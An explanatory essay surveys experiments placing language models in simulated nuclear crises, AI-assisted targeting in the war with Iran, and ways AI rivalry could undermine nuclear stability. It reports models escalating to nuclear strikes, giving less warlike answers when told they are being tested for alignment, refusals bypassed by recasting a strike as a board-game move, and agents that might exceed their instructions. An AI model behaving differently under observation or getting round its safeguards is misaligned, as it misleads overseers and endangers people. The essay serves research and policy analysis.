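Researchers cannot test an AI adviser in a real nuclear crisis, so they put language models into simulated ones, usually as a country's leader rather than an adviser. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had a language model run eight invented nations for 14 turns, choosing from a list of actions ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes. They ran three scenarios, which began with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack, ten times with each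 of five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2.

All five models escalated at least some of the time, often suddenly and without a clear pattern. Some began arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. A base version of GPT-4 was the most violent. It lacked the later training that makes a chatbot follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how the products a military would buy would behave. But the other four models had that training and still escalated.

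*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared people with AI models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. More than 100 national security experts played in teams as advisers to the President, and the researchers then simulated the same teams with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the first of two moves, players recommended a response and set rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon.

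The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. On the rest they differed systematically, and the models could be more aggressive. Their aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers asked for a simulated discussion or just for the team's decision. The simulated players hardly responded to one another, and giving them different backgrounds and preferences did not reproduce the differences among real people. This is a drawback for nuclear advice, since disagreement among advisers is one of the main safeguards against a bad order, and the members of a simulated expert panel might all give the same opinion.

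### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In the best-known recent experiment, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960 (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

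On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that an accident would make it more severe, and the opponent could not tell that the escalation was accidental.

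Twelve games had a deadline written into the scenario, after which a losing position would become final. The other nine had none, though play stopped after 40 turns. The table leaves out games between copies of the same model when counting wins, but includes them in the percentages:

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached the "tactical use" level or higher | Reached the "strategic threat" level or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
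|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. Without one, it reached the tactical level only 17 per cent of the time, and when it played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear threats in 40 turns, even though one was slowly losing ground. With a deadline, it reached the tactical level in every game. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and then, just before the deadline, ordered multiple nuclear strikes on military targets. The accident rule turned these into all-out war. GPT-5.2's other all-out war was also an accident, while Gemini chose all-out war on the fourth turn of a game.

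Payne points out that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, such as a threat to the regime's survival, so time pressure may not explain the whole change. But a President considering launch under attack always has a deadline, so a test that gave a model unlimited time could miss the behaviour that matters most.

In all 21 games, no model used any of the eight options ranging from a minimal concession to surrender. At most, models reduced the level of violence. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of nuclear moves.

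The models' forecasts were fairly accurate except at the most important moments. In one game, Claude was close to winning with one turn left. It took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weak resolve and predicted that GPT-5.2 would at most stage a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. In another game, Gemini noted that its opponent's empty threats might conceal preparations for a real strike, but still forecast only a threat. A program that forecast China's behaviour from decades of nuclear restraint could fail in the same way, since a country that is losing a war may not act as it did in peacetime.

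Newspapers widely quoted a figure of 95 per cent from this study, but accounts differ on what it measures. Peters writes that AI used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the simulated conflicts, while King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers to threats. The paper reports that both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of games, and that at least one side reached the level marked "tactical use" in the same percentage of games.

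Even the 95 per cent figure may overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons, if Payne counted every game in which a model reached the tactical level or higher. Some actions above that level are only threats, including the strategic threat at which Claude usually stopped. In one game, Claude explained that this choice meant "staying below actual nuclear use".

### Newer tests and small changes in wording

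A much larger test found little nuclear use. Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI models, built the benchmark with the think tank CSIS and announced it on December 3, 2026, in *Introducing NDM Bench* (2026). In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) describe 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, about half of them on escalation. They asked eight models multiple-choice questions, repeating each one five times, and collected about 380,000 answers.

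In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers. Both this test and Payne's included GPT-5.2, so differences between models cannot fully explain the gap between the two results.

Part of the gap arises because Jensen and colleagues counted single answers, whereas Payne counted whole games. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of nuclear use in the benchmark, at 1.9 per cent. A model that chose a nuclear strike at that rate would have about a 32 per cent chance of choosing at least one in 20 independent decisions (1 − 0.981²⁰). Decisions in a real crisis would not be independent, but a low rate per answer can still mean a substantial risk over a long crisis.

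The answers were also inconsistent. The models gave the same answer in all five repetitions for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, a model chose a nuclear option in some repetitions and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked such a question once might receive advice to make a nuclear threat, when asking again would have produced a conventional option. Gemini gave the most consistent answers in this part of the test but also chose nuclear use most often, so consistency does not prove restraint.

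The models' answers depended more on which country they were advising than on whether alarming sentences were added to the scenario. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this difference may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear policies. For example, the models often mentioned China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

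Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, tried a cruder version of the same idea in November. In one scenario, an enemy missile battery is about to kill 1,000 civilians, and destroying it would kill 1,000 civilians on the other side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ordered the strike in 27 of 32 runs when the people near the battery were Chinese and in none when they were American. It struck China in 10 of 12 runs when playing the United States, but never struck the United States when playing China. This was an informal test, and the larger Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the pattern. But a forecasting tool with the same bias would lead American planners to underestimate the chance that China would hit back.

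The language of the model's reasoning can also matter. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) gave nine models the role of adviser to a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate, so that launching guaranteed victory. The prompt said that the country's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Four models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, recommended a launch in at least 83 per cent of runs in every scenario and every language.

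Claude Sonnet 4.6 was less predictable. When its side was already winning, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In another version of that scenario, Touchent told it to do all its analysis in English, and the launch rate rose to 93 per cent. With the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 per cent. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in English when its side was winning or level, but did so in 90 per cent of runs when its side was losing.

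Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all of them answered when the same decision appeared as a move in a board game. A model's refusal in an obvious safety test is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a planner who described targets and forces in neutral military language.

In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a full-scale war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied the chance of success, public support, casualties and cost, and did not mention nuclear weapons. The average answer was 20.7. When he added the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", the average fell to 7.3, with a drop in every model.

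The extra sentence also changed what influenced the answers. The chance of success mattered most for 17 of the 20 models without it, while civilian casualties mattered most for 12 with it. Chupilkin concludes only that the models responded to being told about the test, not that they were being deceptive. Either way, a model that passes an announced safety test may give a military buyer more warlike advice in use. Companies have since released newer models, which may not behave like the ones in these studies.

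### From games to a real crisis

The rules of a game can encourage escalation whichever model is playing. In Payne's simulation, the side that chose the more escalatory action on a turn generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear strikes damaged both sides' forces, but mutual destruction ended the game only if both chose all-out war on the same turn. A real leader would face radiation, millions of deaths and perhaps the end of the country. Models may have escalated in the simulation simply because its rules rewarded escalation.

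League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, found support for this explanation. Their AI players ran two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, set their own goals and described their moves freely instead of choosing from a list. The players avoided war, although they held some nuclear demonstrations. When one country received more tactical nuclear weapons, they again avoided war and held no demonstrations. They used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told that country's player to settle the dispute on its own terms. The study ran each version only a few times, so the result is suggestive at best.

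A military tool would have an objective, and a President who asked it how to stop a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would be giving it much the same kind of instruction that preceded nuclear use in League and Dawson's game. Careful wording might reduce the danger. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier wargame substantially reduced escalation. That is encouraging, but it also means that whoever sets up the tool has a lot of influence over its advice.

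A competing explanation lies in the training data. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that models learn from far more writing about coercion and the logic of nuclear war than about de-escalation. Leaders who quietly back down give others less to write about. Models also learn from fiction. When Rivera and colleagues asked the base version of GPT-4 to explain its actions, one of its answers reproduced the opening text of *Star Wars*.

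Fiction could also encourage restraint. Touchent suggests that Japanese films and books about the atomic bombings may explain why some models hesitated when they reasoned in Japanese. This is only a guess, since outsiders cannot inspect the training data and none of the models mentioned Hiroshima.

These experiments mostly lack a human decision-maker who receives the advice. The models in Payne's games gave the orders, and those in the benchmark answered a questionnaire. A President could reject a recommendation, ask an adviser what was wrong with it or call the other side's leader. But a President with only a few minutes might accept advice that would look absurd the next day. The simulations show what a program might recommend, but not how often anyone would follow it.

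There is also little evidence on how the models compare with people. Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts, and Payne's games had no human players. Payne calls the models' rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, since no country has used nuclear weapons in a crisis between great powers. But he adds that the record covers only about 80 years and that luck may have played a part. The objection that the stakes are invented also applies to human wargame players, who know that nobody will die.

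These weaknesses make the exact percentages a poor guide to a real crisis, but the instability of the answers is harder to dismiss. Changing the language, country or deadline altered the recommendations, and so did repeating the same question. Some of these conditions would change from hour to hour in a real crisis.

### The case for using such tools

The Heritage Foundation posted Peters's article on its website on August 11, 2026, noting that it had first run in RealClearDefense. Peters opposes letting AI choose targets or decide on a nuclear strike, but he wants the Pentagon to use language models and other AI to understand "escalation pathways", the sequences of moves and replies through which a war could grow. For instance, planners might find a conventional attack on Chinese strategic targets attractive without realising how likely it was to provoke a nuclear response.

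This is a serious argument, because planners have to make such judgements with or without software. They may misread China, agree with one another too easily or overlook a possible reply. A program that listed the replies they had missed would be useful even if it could not predict which one China would choose. Peters goes further and asks for probabilities. He concludes that refusing to use AI would be irresponsible "if AI models can predict that better than humans can".

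Nobody has shown that AI models can predict how an opponent will behave in a nuclear crisis. Researchers could test forecasts against past conventional crises, though the models' training data may include how those crises ended. There is no comparable record of nuclear wars. Payne's games at least give reason for caution, since the models predicted one another fairly well until an opponent under pressure changed its behaviour.

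For RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay supplied an AI model with military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from wargames, and ran hundreds of simulations of wars such as a conflict over Taiwan in 2030. In these simulations, countries that used nuclear weapons first usually did so when they were about to lose the regional war, well before their own survival was in doubt. Nuclear use tended to remain limited, and the most common results were stalemates, pauses or bargaining after severe damage.

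Keay says human tabletop exercises led him to similar conclusions about when nuclear use begins. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he had given the model material from wargames. He wants the tool to show many possible routes to escalation, so that leaders rely less on a single theory of how a war would unfold. He does not claim that it can predict a war.

Matlin (2026), in *Position*, would restrict even this use. He argues that no wargame run with language models should inform planning, policy or a crisis response unless its makers can provide a safety case that others can audit. One danger he identifies is escalation through adjudication, which can arise when the same model chooses a country's moves and determines their outcomes. If its outcomes wrongly showed that limited nuclear strikes usually end wars, running the game a thousand times would only repeat the error.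 Matlin would use such games to find faults in AI advisers, not to draw lessons about war.

The case for these tools is much stronger in peacetime than during an attack. Analysts with several months could repeat each question hundreds of times, change the wording, compare models and ask experts on China to criticise the results, but a President with a few minutes to decide could do none of this. Peacetime use would still carry some risk, because the analysis could shape the strike options that planners put in the President's black book, and the people using the book in a crisis might not know where its assumptions came from.

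### AI targeting in the war with Iran

Operation Epic Fury, the conventional air and missile campaign against Iran, began on February 28, 2026. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Maven, made by Palantir, combines data from many sources and lets planners prepare a strike in one program. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that Maven reduces hours or days of work to minutes and draws on language models such as Anthropic's Claude.

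The Next Web (2026) reports that American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the campaign, or about one every 86 seconds. This pace suggests how much checking the campaign required, although officers could have had more than 86 seconds to consider each target, since many people could work at once and planners may have approved many of the targets earlier.

On the first day, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports more than 100 schoolchildren killed, while Klare reports over 170 dead, most of them students. The school shared a block with buildings used by the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to Just Security.

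Most of what is known about the cause comes from officials who spoke to journalists. Klare cites a *New York Times* report that an American investigation had found the United States responsible. Futurism, summarising the same newspaper's reporting, describes a preliminary finding that officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials called the strike a human error. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted one person who said the building was an approved target that had been identified as a factory, and another who said an arms depot in the same area was a target.

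Five months after the strike, the Pentagon had not published its findings or accepted responsibility, according to Airwars. Amnesty International USA reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to limit the Secretary of Defense's travel budget until he released the investigation.

No public finding shows that AI selected the Minab school as a target. Investigators were examining whether AI models or other data-processing software had contributed, but Semafor's sources blamed people and old data instead. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites reporting that the attack did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools. The available evidence therefore does not support the claim that Claude chose the target, although the Pentagon has not published anything that rules it out.

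Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told an interviewer that he did not know how the military had used Claude, but that he thought the military had followed the company's principle that "a human makes the final decision". Under that principle, a human is responsible for the decision, but it would not have protected the school. If the preliminary finding is right, people approved the target because their information was wrong.

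Better software might have helped. Semafor notes that public information showed a school at the site, and that satellite pictures showed new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who didn't compare these pictures with older ones had little reason to doubt the target. A program that compared them automatically could have raised an alert, but one that only sped up strike preparation would have passed the old error along faster. Nuclear planners also choose targets long before a President might need them, and in a crisis nobody may have time to ask when the pictures were last checked.

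## How could rivalry in AI lead to a nuclear war nobody intended?

The error behind the Minab strike seems to have arisen inside one military. Rivalry creates another source of error because each government must also guess what its opponent's weapons and software can do and what its opponent fears. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes a stable relationship as one in which neither side feels pressure to strike first, even in a crisis. War could then start only if a government deliberately chose it.

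Rivalry in AI could weaken that stability through attacks on satellites and networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces, the tracking of weapons that are supposed to survive a first strike, pressure to decide faster, and intrusions into command networks. Horowitz thinks it is too early to measure any of these effects. The case for each therefore rests on reasoning, history from before modern AI, and guesses about where the technology is going.

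### Attacks on shared satellites and networks

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (Acton, 2018) describes how a conventional war between the United States and either China or Russia could become nuclear by mistake. If China were firing conventional missiles at American bases in the Pacific, it would have a good military reason to disable the American early-warning satellites that were detecting the launches and alerting the defences. But the President also relies on those satellites for warning of a nuclear attack, so Washington might conclude that China was disabling them in preparation for a nuclear strike. Acton calls this mistake "misinterpreted warning".

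He also describes a "damage-limitation window". The United States openly plans for strikes on enemy nuclear forces to limit the damage those forces could do. If Washington thought it was about to lose the sensors and links that such strikes depend on, it might feel pressure to strike while it still could. In a later preface, Acton stressed that these strikes would almost certainly fail to disarm Russia or China. Leaders might still be reluctant to give up the option, partly because they might not understand how badly it would work.

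Carnegie Endowment teams from Russia and China list several forms of entanglement: missiles and aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, nuclear and conventional forces that share bases or support, and non-nuclear threats to nuclear weapons and their command systems. China's DF-26 missile, for example, can carry either kind of warhead. Acton (2020), in *Is It a Nuke?*, warns that it is becoming harder to tell nuclear from conventional weapons before they are launched. He told Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear* that American forces might destroy nuclear-armed DF-26s they believed were conventional, which China would see as extremely escalatory. A program that recognised the launcher in a satellite picture would not solve this problem, because the picture does not show which kind of warhead the missile carries.

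Acton's *For Better or for Worse* (2019) gives four reasons the danger is growing. Conventional and cyber weapons can reach more parts of the command system. Nuclear forces rely more on shared equipment. The United States has cut costs since the Cold War and has fewer backups. And all three countries are developing plans for conventional war that include attacks on the other side's command networks.

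New weapons can also give a warning system a new conventional role. Early-warning satellites are probably the best existing way to detect the launch of a long-range glide weapon, which early-warning radars would mostly miss. Once the United States has conventional weapons of this kind, Russian and Chinese warning satellites will help defend against them, and American commanders will have a reason to attack those satellites. Acton expects the risk to rise as better technology makes warning sensors more useful in conventional war. AI could add to that risk, because software that merges satellite, radar and intelligence data within seconds would make the sensors much more useful.

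Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, reject most of this reasoning. They argue that it depends on "use it or lose it", the idea that a government about to lose its nuclear weapons will fire them first. In their view this is a false dilemma, because the government could instead negotiate, surrender, hit back with conventional weapons, send its submarines to sea or hide its mobile missiles. Launching a nuclear attack on the United States would be worse than any of these, because American submarines would survive it and the attacker would bring on the strike it feared.

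Kroenig and Massa also raise a practical objection. A bomber flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour that radar detects 100 kilometres away will arrive in about six minutes, which is too little time to identify the aircraft, reach the country's leader, decide on a nuclear strike and carry it out. If the bomber then drops conventional bombs, the leader can call off any nuclear response. Shared systems may even help stability, because an enemy has to find and destroy more targets before it can be confident it has disarmed the other side. Kroenig and Massa find no case in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War or the rivalry between India and Pakistan in which using or threatening such systems led to nuclear escalation.

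Their argument is convincing about a calculated nuclear strike by the weaker side, but less so about the steps a frightened government might take before that. They concede it is "plausible" that putting forces on alert or letting junior commanders launch could increase the risk of an accident. The historical record is also not very reassuring, since no country has yet attacked another's nuclear warning satellites during a war. Acton's "damage-limitation window" concerns the United States, whose forces are not the vulnerable ones.

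### Should nuclear and conventional forces plan together?

American planners want closer conventional-nuclear integration, which means preparing conventional and nuclear forces to operate together and preparing conventional forces to keep fighting after an enemy has used a nuclear weapon. One reason is that a nuclear war would probably begin with conventional fighting. Wirtz and Larsen cite studies and wargames about Asia in which most plausible routes to nuclear use start with a conventional crisis over an ally. In December 2025, the National Defense University published a study, commissioned by STRATCOM, of escalation in a war over Taiwan. The study treated conventional-nuclear integration as one of the main issues.

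Integration could lower the risk if the same people consider both the conventional and nuclear sides of a decision. An officer choosing conventional targets might learn that a Chinese radar also warns of nuclear attack, and leave it alone. Acton's simplest proposal is to make a senior official responsible for spotting such dangers in war plans and purchases. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) also recommend starting with greater awareness inside each government, which needs no agreement with a rival. That awareness still seems limited. A commentary in Breaking Defense (2024) complained that conventional commanders are often sceptical of integrated planning and pass the questions on to STRATCOM.

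Integration could raise the risk if it means more shared equipment. The research company NSI cites the infrared warning satellites as its example and advises the United States to depend less on such fragile systems.

Separating nuclear and conventional systems has a Cold War precedent. Norway and Denmark had American Honest John rockets with only conventional warheads, and according to War on the Rocks, their leaders worried that an enemy would assume the United States had secretly stored nuclear warheads nearby. Both sides in the Cold War eventually took steps of their own to reduce such confusion. However, separate equipment costs more, and a network that shares many satellites may be harder to destroy than a small one used only for nuclear forces. It is probably safest to plan jointly but keep at least some communications and sensors separate.

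### Tracking the weapons that are supposed to survive

Russia and China protect some of their nuclear missiles by moving them around on large trucks, and both also have missile submarines. If AI could find these weapons, their owners might doubt that they could retaliate after a first strike. After a series of workshops with nuclear and AI experts, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn raised this possibility in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018), a paper for RAND, a research organisation that often works for the Pentagon. They warned that even a modest improvement in combining data about missiles might "substantially undermine a state's sense of security" (quoted in Defense One, *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War*, 2018).

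A tracking system would use radar satellites, drones and intercepted signals. One program would distinguish possible launchers from ordinary trucks. Another would work out which sightings, from different times and sensors, were of the same vehicle, and perhaps predict where it would go next. The system would then send the location to a weapon. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reports that the United States, China and Russia were sharply increasing their investment in this work. It also predicts arms races, since a country can compensate for better tracking by building more missiles.

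After finding a mobile launcher, an attacker would need to keep watching it, and either redirect the weapon in flight or destroy a large area. During an ICBM's 30-minute flight, a launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could get 20 kilometres away. A missile fired from a nearby submarine might arrive in ten minutes, but the launcher could still drive almost seven kilometres in that time. It could also hide in a tunnel, under a bridge or beneath netting.

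An attacker would also have to destroy nearly every weapon at once. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, an average of five launchers will survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.6 per cent (0.95¹⁰⁰). Even with a 99 per cent chance for each launcher, the chance of destroying them all is about 37 per cent. An error in the tracking software would make the results less predictable, because it could cause the attacker to miss a whole group of launchers.

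Submarines are even harder to find. Sam Winter-Levy, who studies AI and national security at the Carnegie Endowment, gave some of the reasons on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Seawater blocks almost all radar and other electromagnetic signals. Low-frequency sound travels a long way through water, but the ocean distorts it and is full of other noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other.

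AI could help find submarines by combining faint clues, such as sound, small disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field and the wake that a moving submarine may leave on the surface. It could also control underwater drones. Horowitz describes Task Force Ocean, an American naval research effort that sought to collect ocean data and train software to track submarines better than people can. He also notes that sensors could watch narrow passages that submarines have to cross, such as the gaps between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom. But the drones have limited batteries and cannot easily send messages through water, and covering an ocean would take an enormous number of them.

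The other side would respond with countermeasures, often cheap ones. A navy could play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, jam sensors or feed them false data. Russian and Chinese submarines usually patrol near home, where their own forces can help protect them. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

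Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The United States did not use this advantage to attempt a disarming strike. Such a strike would also have had to destroy the Soviet land-based missiles, and a single surviving submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's count.

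### Could an AI lead make a disarming strike affordable?

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost, not physics, has been the main obstacle to a disarming strike. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, the defender goes bankrupt first. But if AI did most of the engineering and cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000, the interceptor would be cheaper than the missile. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment to about a tenth.

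A country with a large lead could then afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would look for launchers and submarine wakes, and in clear weather other satellites would search the top 200 metres of the ocean with lasers. Underwater drones would follow any submarines the satellites found. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit, a far larger version of what Golden Dome's planners have in mind, would stop the missiles that survived the first strike. More accurate weapons would also need less explosive power. Pimpale suggests that a strike might kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions, which could weaken the moral taboo against it.

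The cost estimate is the weak part of this argument. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, in which research and administration make up roughly half to two thirds of spending. Even if AI eliminated all of that spending, 31 to 51 per cent of the original total would remain, so a tenfold fall would also require much cheaper manufacturing and parts. Pimpale expects savings there too, because design and testing often make up most of the price of a specialised part. That may be true of some satellite components, but it does not show that a country could build and coordinate all these systems for a tenth of the cost.

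Launching the satellites and interceptors would also take years, and rivals could watch. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a large technological lead might make a disarming strike possible, but not certain enough to justify the risk. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who appeared with Winter-Levy, asks whether a President would really trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons. Nobody could fully test its results without starting the war.

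But countermeasures may not always keep up. A crew can put netting over a launcher in minutes, but *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. If AI greatly speeds up research, an attacker might find a new way to locate submarines long before anyone could build a different kind of submarine. That possibility is the best reason not to treat today's physical limits as permanent.

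Fear of missile tracking could do harm long before the tracking works, and even if it never does. A country that expects its rival to be able to find its missiles in ten years has reason to build more of them now and to prepare to launch them on warning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how nuclear powers might drift towards hair-trigger alert and have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously.

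### When would a leader want to strike first?

Schelling (1960) complained in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that novelists had been more explicit than analysts about how an accidental war might begin. A simple model helps make part of the reasoning explicit.

Let L₀ be the loss a leader expects after striking first, mostly from enemy weapons that survive and retaliate. Let L₁ be the loss if the enemy strikes first, and let *q* be the leader's estimate of the probability that the enemy is about to attack. Striking first costs L₀ whether or not the enemy was really going to attack. Waiting costs L₁ with probability *q* and nothing otherwise, so its expected cost is *q* × L₁. The leader therefore expects to lose less by striking if

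*q* > L₀ / L₁

The illustrative numbers below compare an enemy whose forces would mostly survive a first strike with one whose forces the leader believes are vulnerable.

| | Enemy forces seem secure | Enemy forces seem vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Loss after striking first (L₀) | 90 | 60 |
| Loss if the enemy strikes first (L₁) | 100 | 100 |
| Striking looks better when *q* exceeds | 90% | 60% |
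| Expected loss from waiting when *q* is 70% | 70 | 70 |
| Better choice when *q* is 70% | Wait | Strike |

The leader in the right-hand column has the same information about the enemy's intentions as the leader on the left and is no more hostile, but believes that a first strike would work fairly well.

In the model, good tracking makes a first strike more tempting mainly for the country that does the tracking. If American software located many Chinese launchers, L₀ would fall for the United States. China would still face American submarines, so its own L₀ would remain high. This agrees with Kroenig and Massa's argument that a vulnerable country has little to gain from attacking first. But Chinese leaders would know that a first strike had become more attractive to Washington, so they would raise their estimate of *q*. They would probably respond by dispersing their missiles and putting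 them on alert. American leaders could mistake this for preparations to attack, and each side's fear would increase the other's.

L₀ is also an estimate. If a program overstated how many launchers it had found, a President could believe L₀ was 60 when it was really 90. The President would then have a reason to strike even when suspicion was low enough that waiting was the better choice.

The model gives the leader only two choices, when real leaders could also negotiate, disperse their forces or wait for better information. It leaves out moral objections to killing millions of people, and treats a war that the leader starts by mistake as no worse than one the enemy had already decided on. It assumes that waiting costs nothing if no attack comes, although a leader might be losing a conventional war in the meantime. It also treats *q* as a known number, when preparing to strike could make the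 enemy more likely to attack. The ratio therefore shows only which changes make striking first more or less tempting, and cannot predict when a war would start.

The same arithmetic applies, with small changes, to launch under attack. L₀ becomes the loss after launching on a warning, and L₁ the loss after waiting when the warning is true. Launching may save some missiles in silos, but it would not stop the warheads already on their way, so L₀ could easily be close to L₁. That is an argument for waiting unless the warning is almost certain.

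### A race to decide faster

Militaries want AI partly so they can act before an enemy has time to respond, which Robert Work, a former Deputy Secretary of Defense, called operating at "machine speed". Horowitz explains how this speed could change a country's plans for using nuclear weapons even if no one used AI to control them. If one country's conventional forces could find and destroy targets much faster, its opponent might fear losing the war, or its leaders, before it had time to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. It could then plan to launch on warning or authorise commanders in advance to launch.

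The first country would then have less time too. If it knew that its opponent could launch its missiles within minutes, its officers would want faster warning and quicker decisions. Both countries would be safer if they both took more time to decide, but neither would want to be the only one to do so. At the extreme, one of them might consider automated retaliation.

Hypersonic missiles also shorten the time available for decisions. Horowitz sees AI as different because people may also hand over part of their judgement to it. Under time pressure, people tend to rely on quick intuition instead of slower reasoning, and they would then find a confident recommendation on a screen especially persuasive.

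This race may not go very far, for several reasons. AI does not shorten an ICBM's flight time, and a country with submarines at sea can retaliate even if it waits. Nuclear powers have long planned for the possibility of a sudden conventional defeat, so a faster conventional war would not be a completely new problem. Leaders also tend to resist arrangements that take decisions away from them. AI could also give them extra minutes to think by analysing warnings more quickly.

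That last benefit depends on what the other side does. If American software saves two minutes and the President uses them to consult another adviser, the risk falls. But if China assumes that the United States will use the two minutes to strike sooner, and changes its plans accordingly, Chinese leaders will have less time to decide. China cannot see how an American President would use the extra time, and the United States cannot prove its intentions by describing the software.

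Even without AI, missile defences, accurate conventional weapons and vulnerable silos give a country reasons to consider a launch-under-attack posture. Acton wrote in 2019 that China seemed to be considering one, most likely as a temporary measure during a crisis.

### Intrusions into command networks

A country that discovers an intruder in its command network cannot be sure whether the intruder only wants to read messages, because someone who can copy files may also be able to alter or delete them. Acton warned in 2018 that a government could mistake cyber espionage against its early-warning systems for a destructive attack. It might find malicious code in one system and wonder how many others were infected.

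AI agents would make the motive even harder to judge, because an autonomous program could malfunction, go beyond its instructions or fall under someone else's control. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for dealing with such incidents between the United States and China. Either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had ordered the attack, according to *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*, a Reuters report on their work in The Jerusalem Post.

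Jiang also worries about exchanges between automated defences. One country's defensive program might respond to suspicious activity by blocking a server or following the intruder back into its own network. The other country's program could treat this as an attack and respond. By the time anyone had worked out what started the exchange, several military systems might have stopped working. Sisson wants to let only people start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, but a defensive program could still cause such an exchange if nobody had classified its actions as an attack.

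Lawfare points out that nobody can hack nuclear weapons directly because they are not connected to a network, and it criticises the assumption that a sufficiently advanced AI could do anything. To launch an American missile, an intruder would also need valid codes and the cooperation of several people. The systems that transmit launch orders are a more plausible target.

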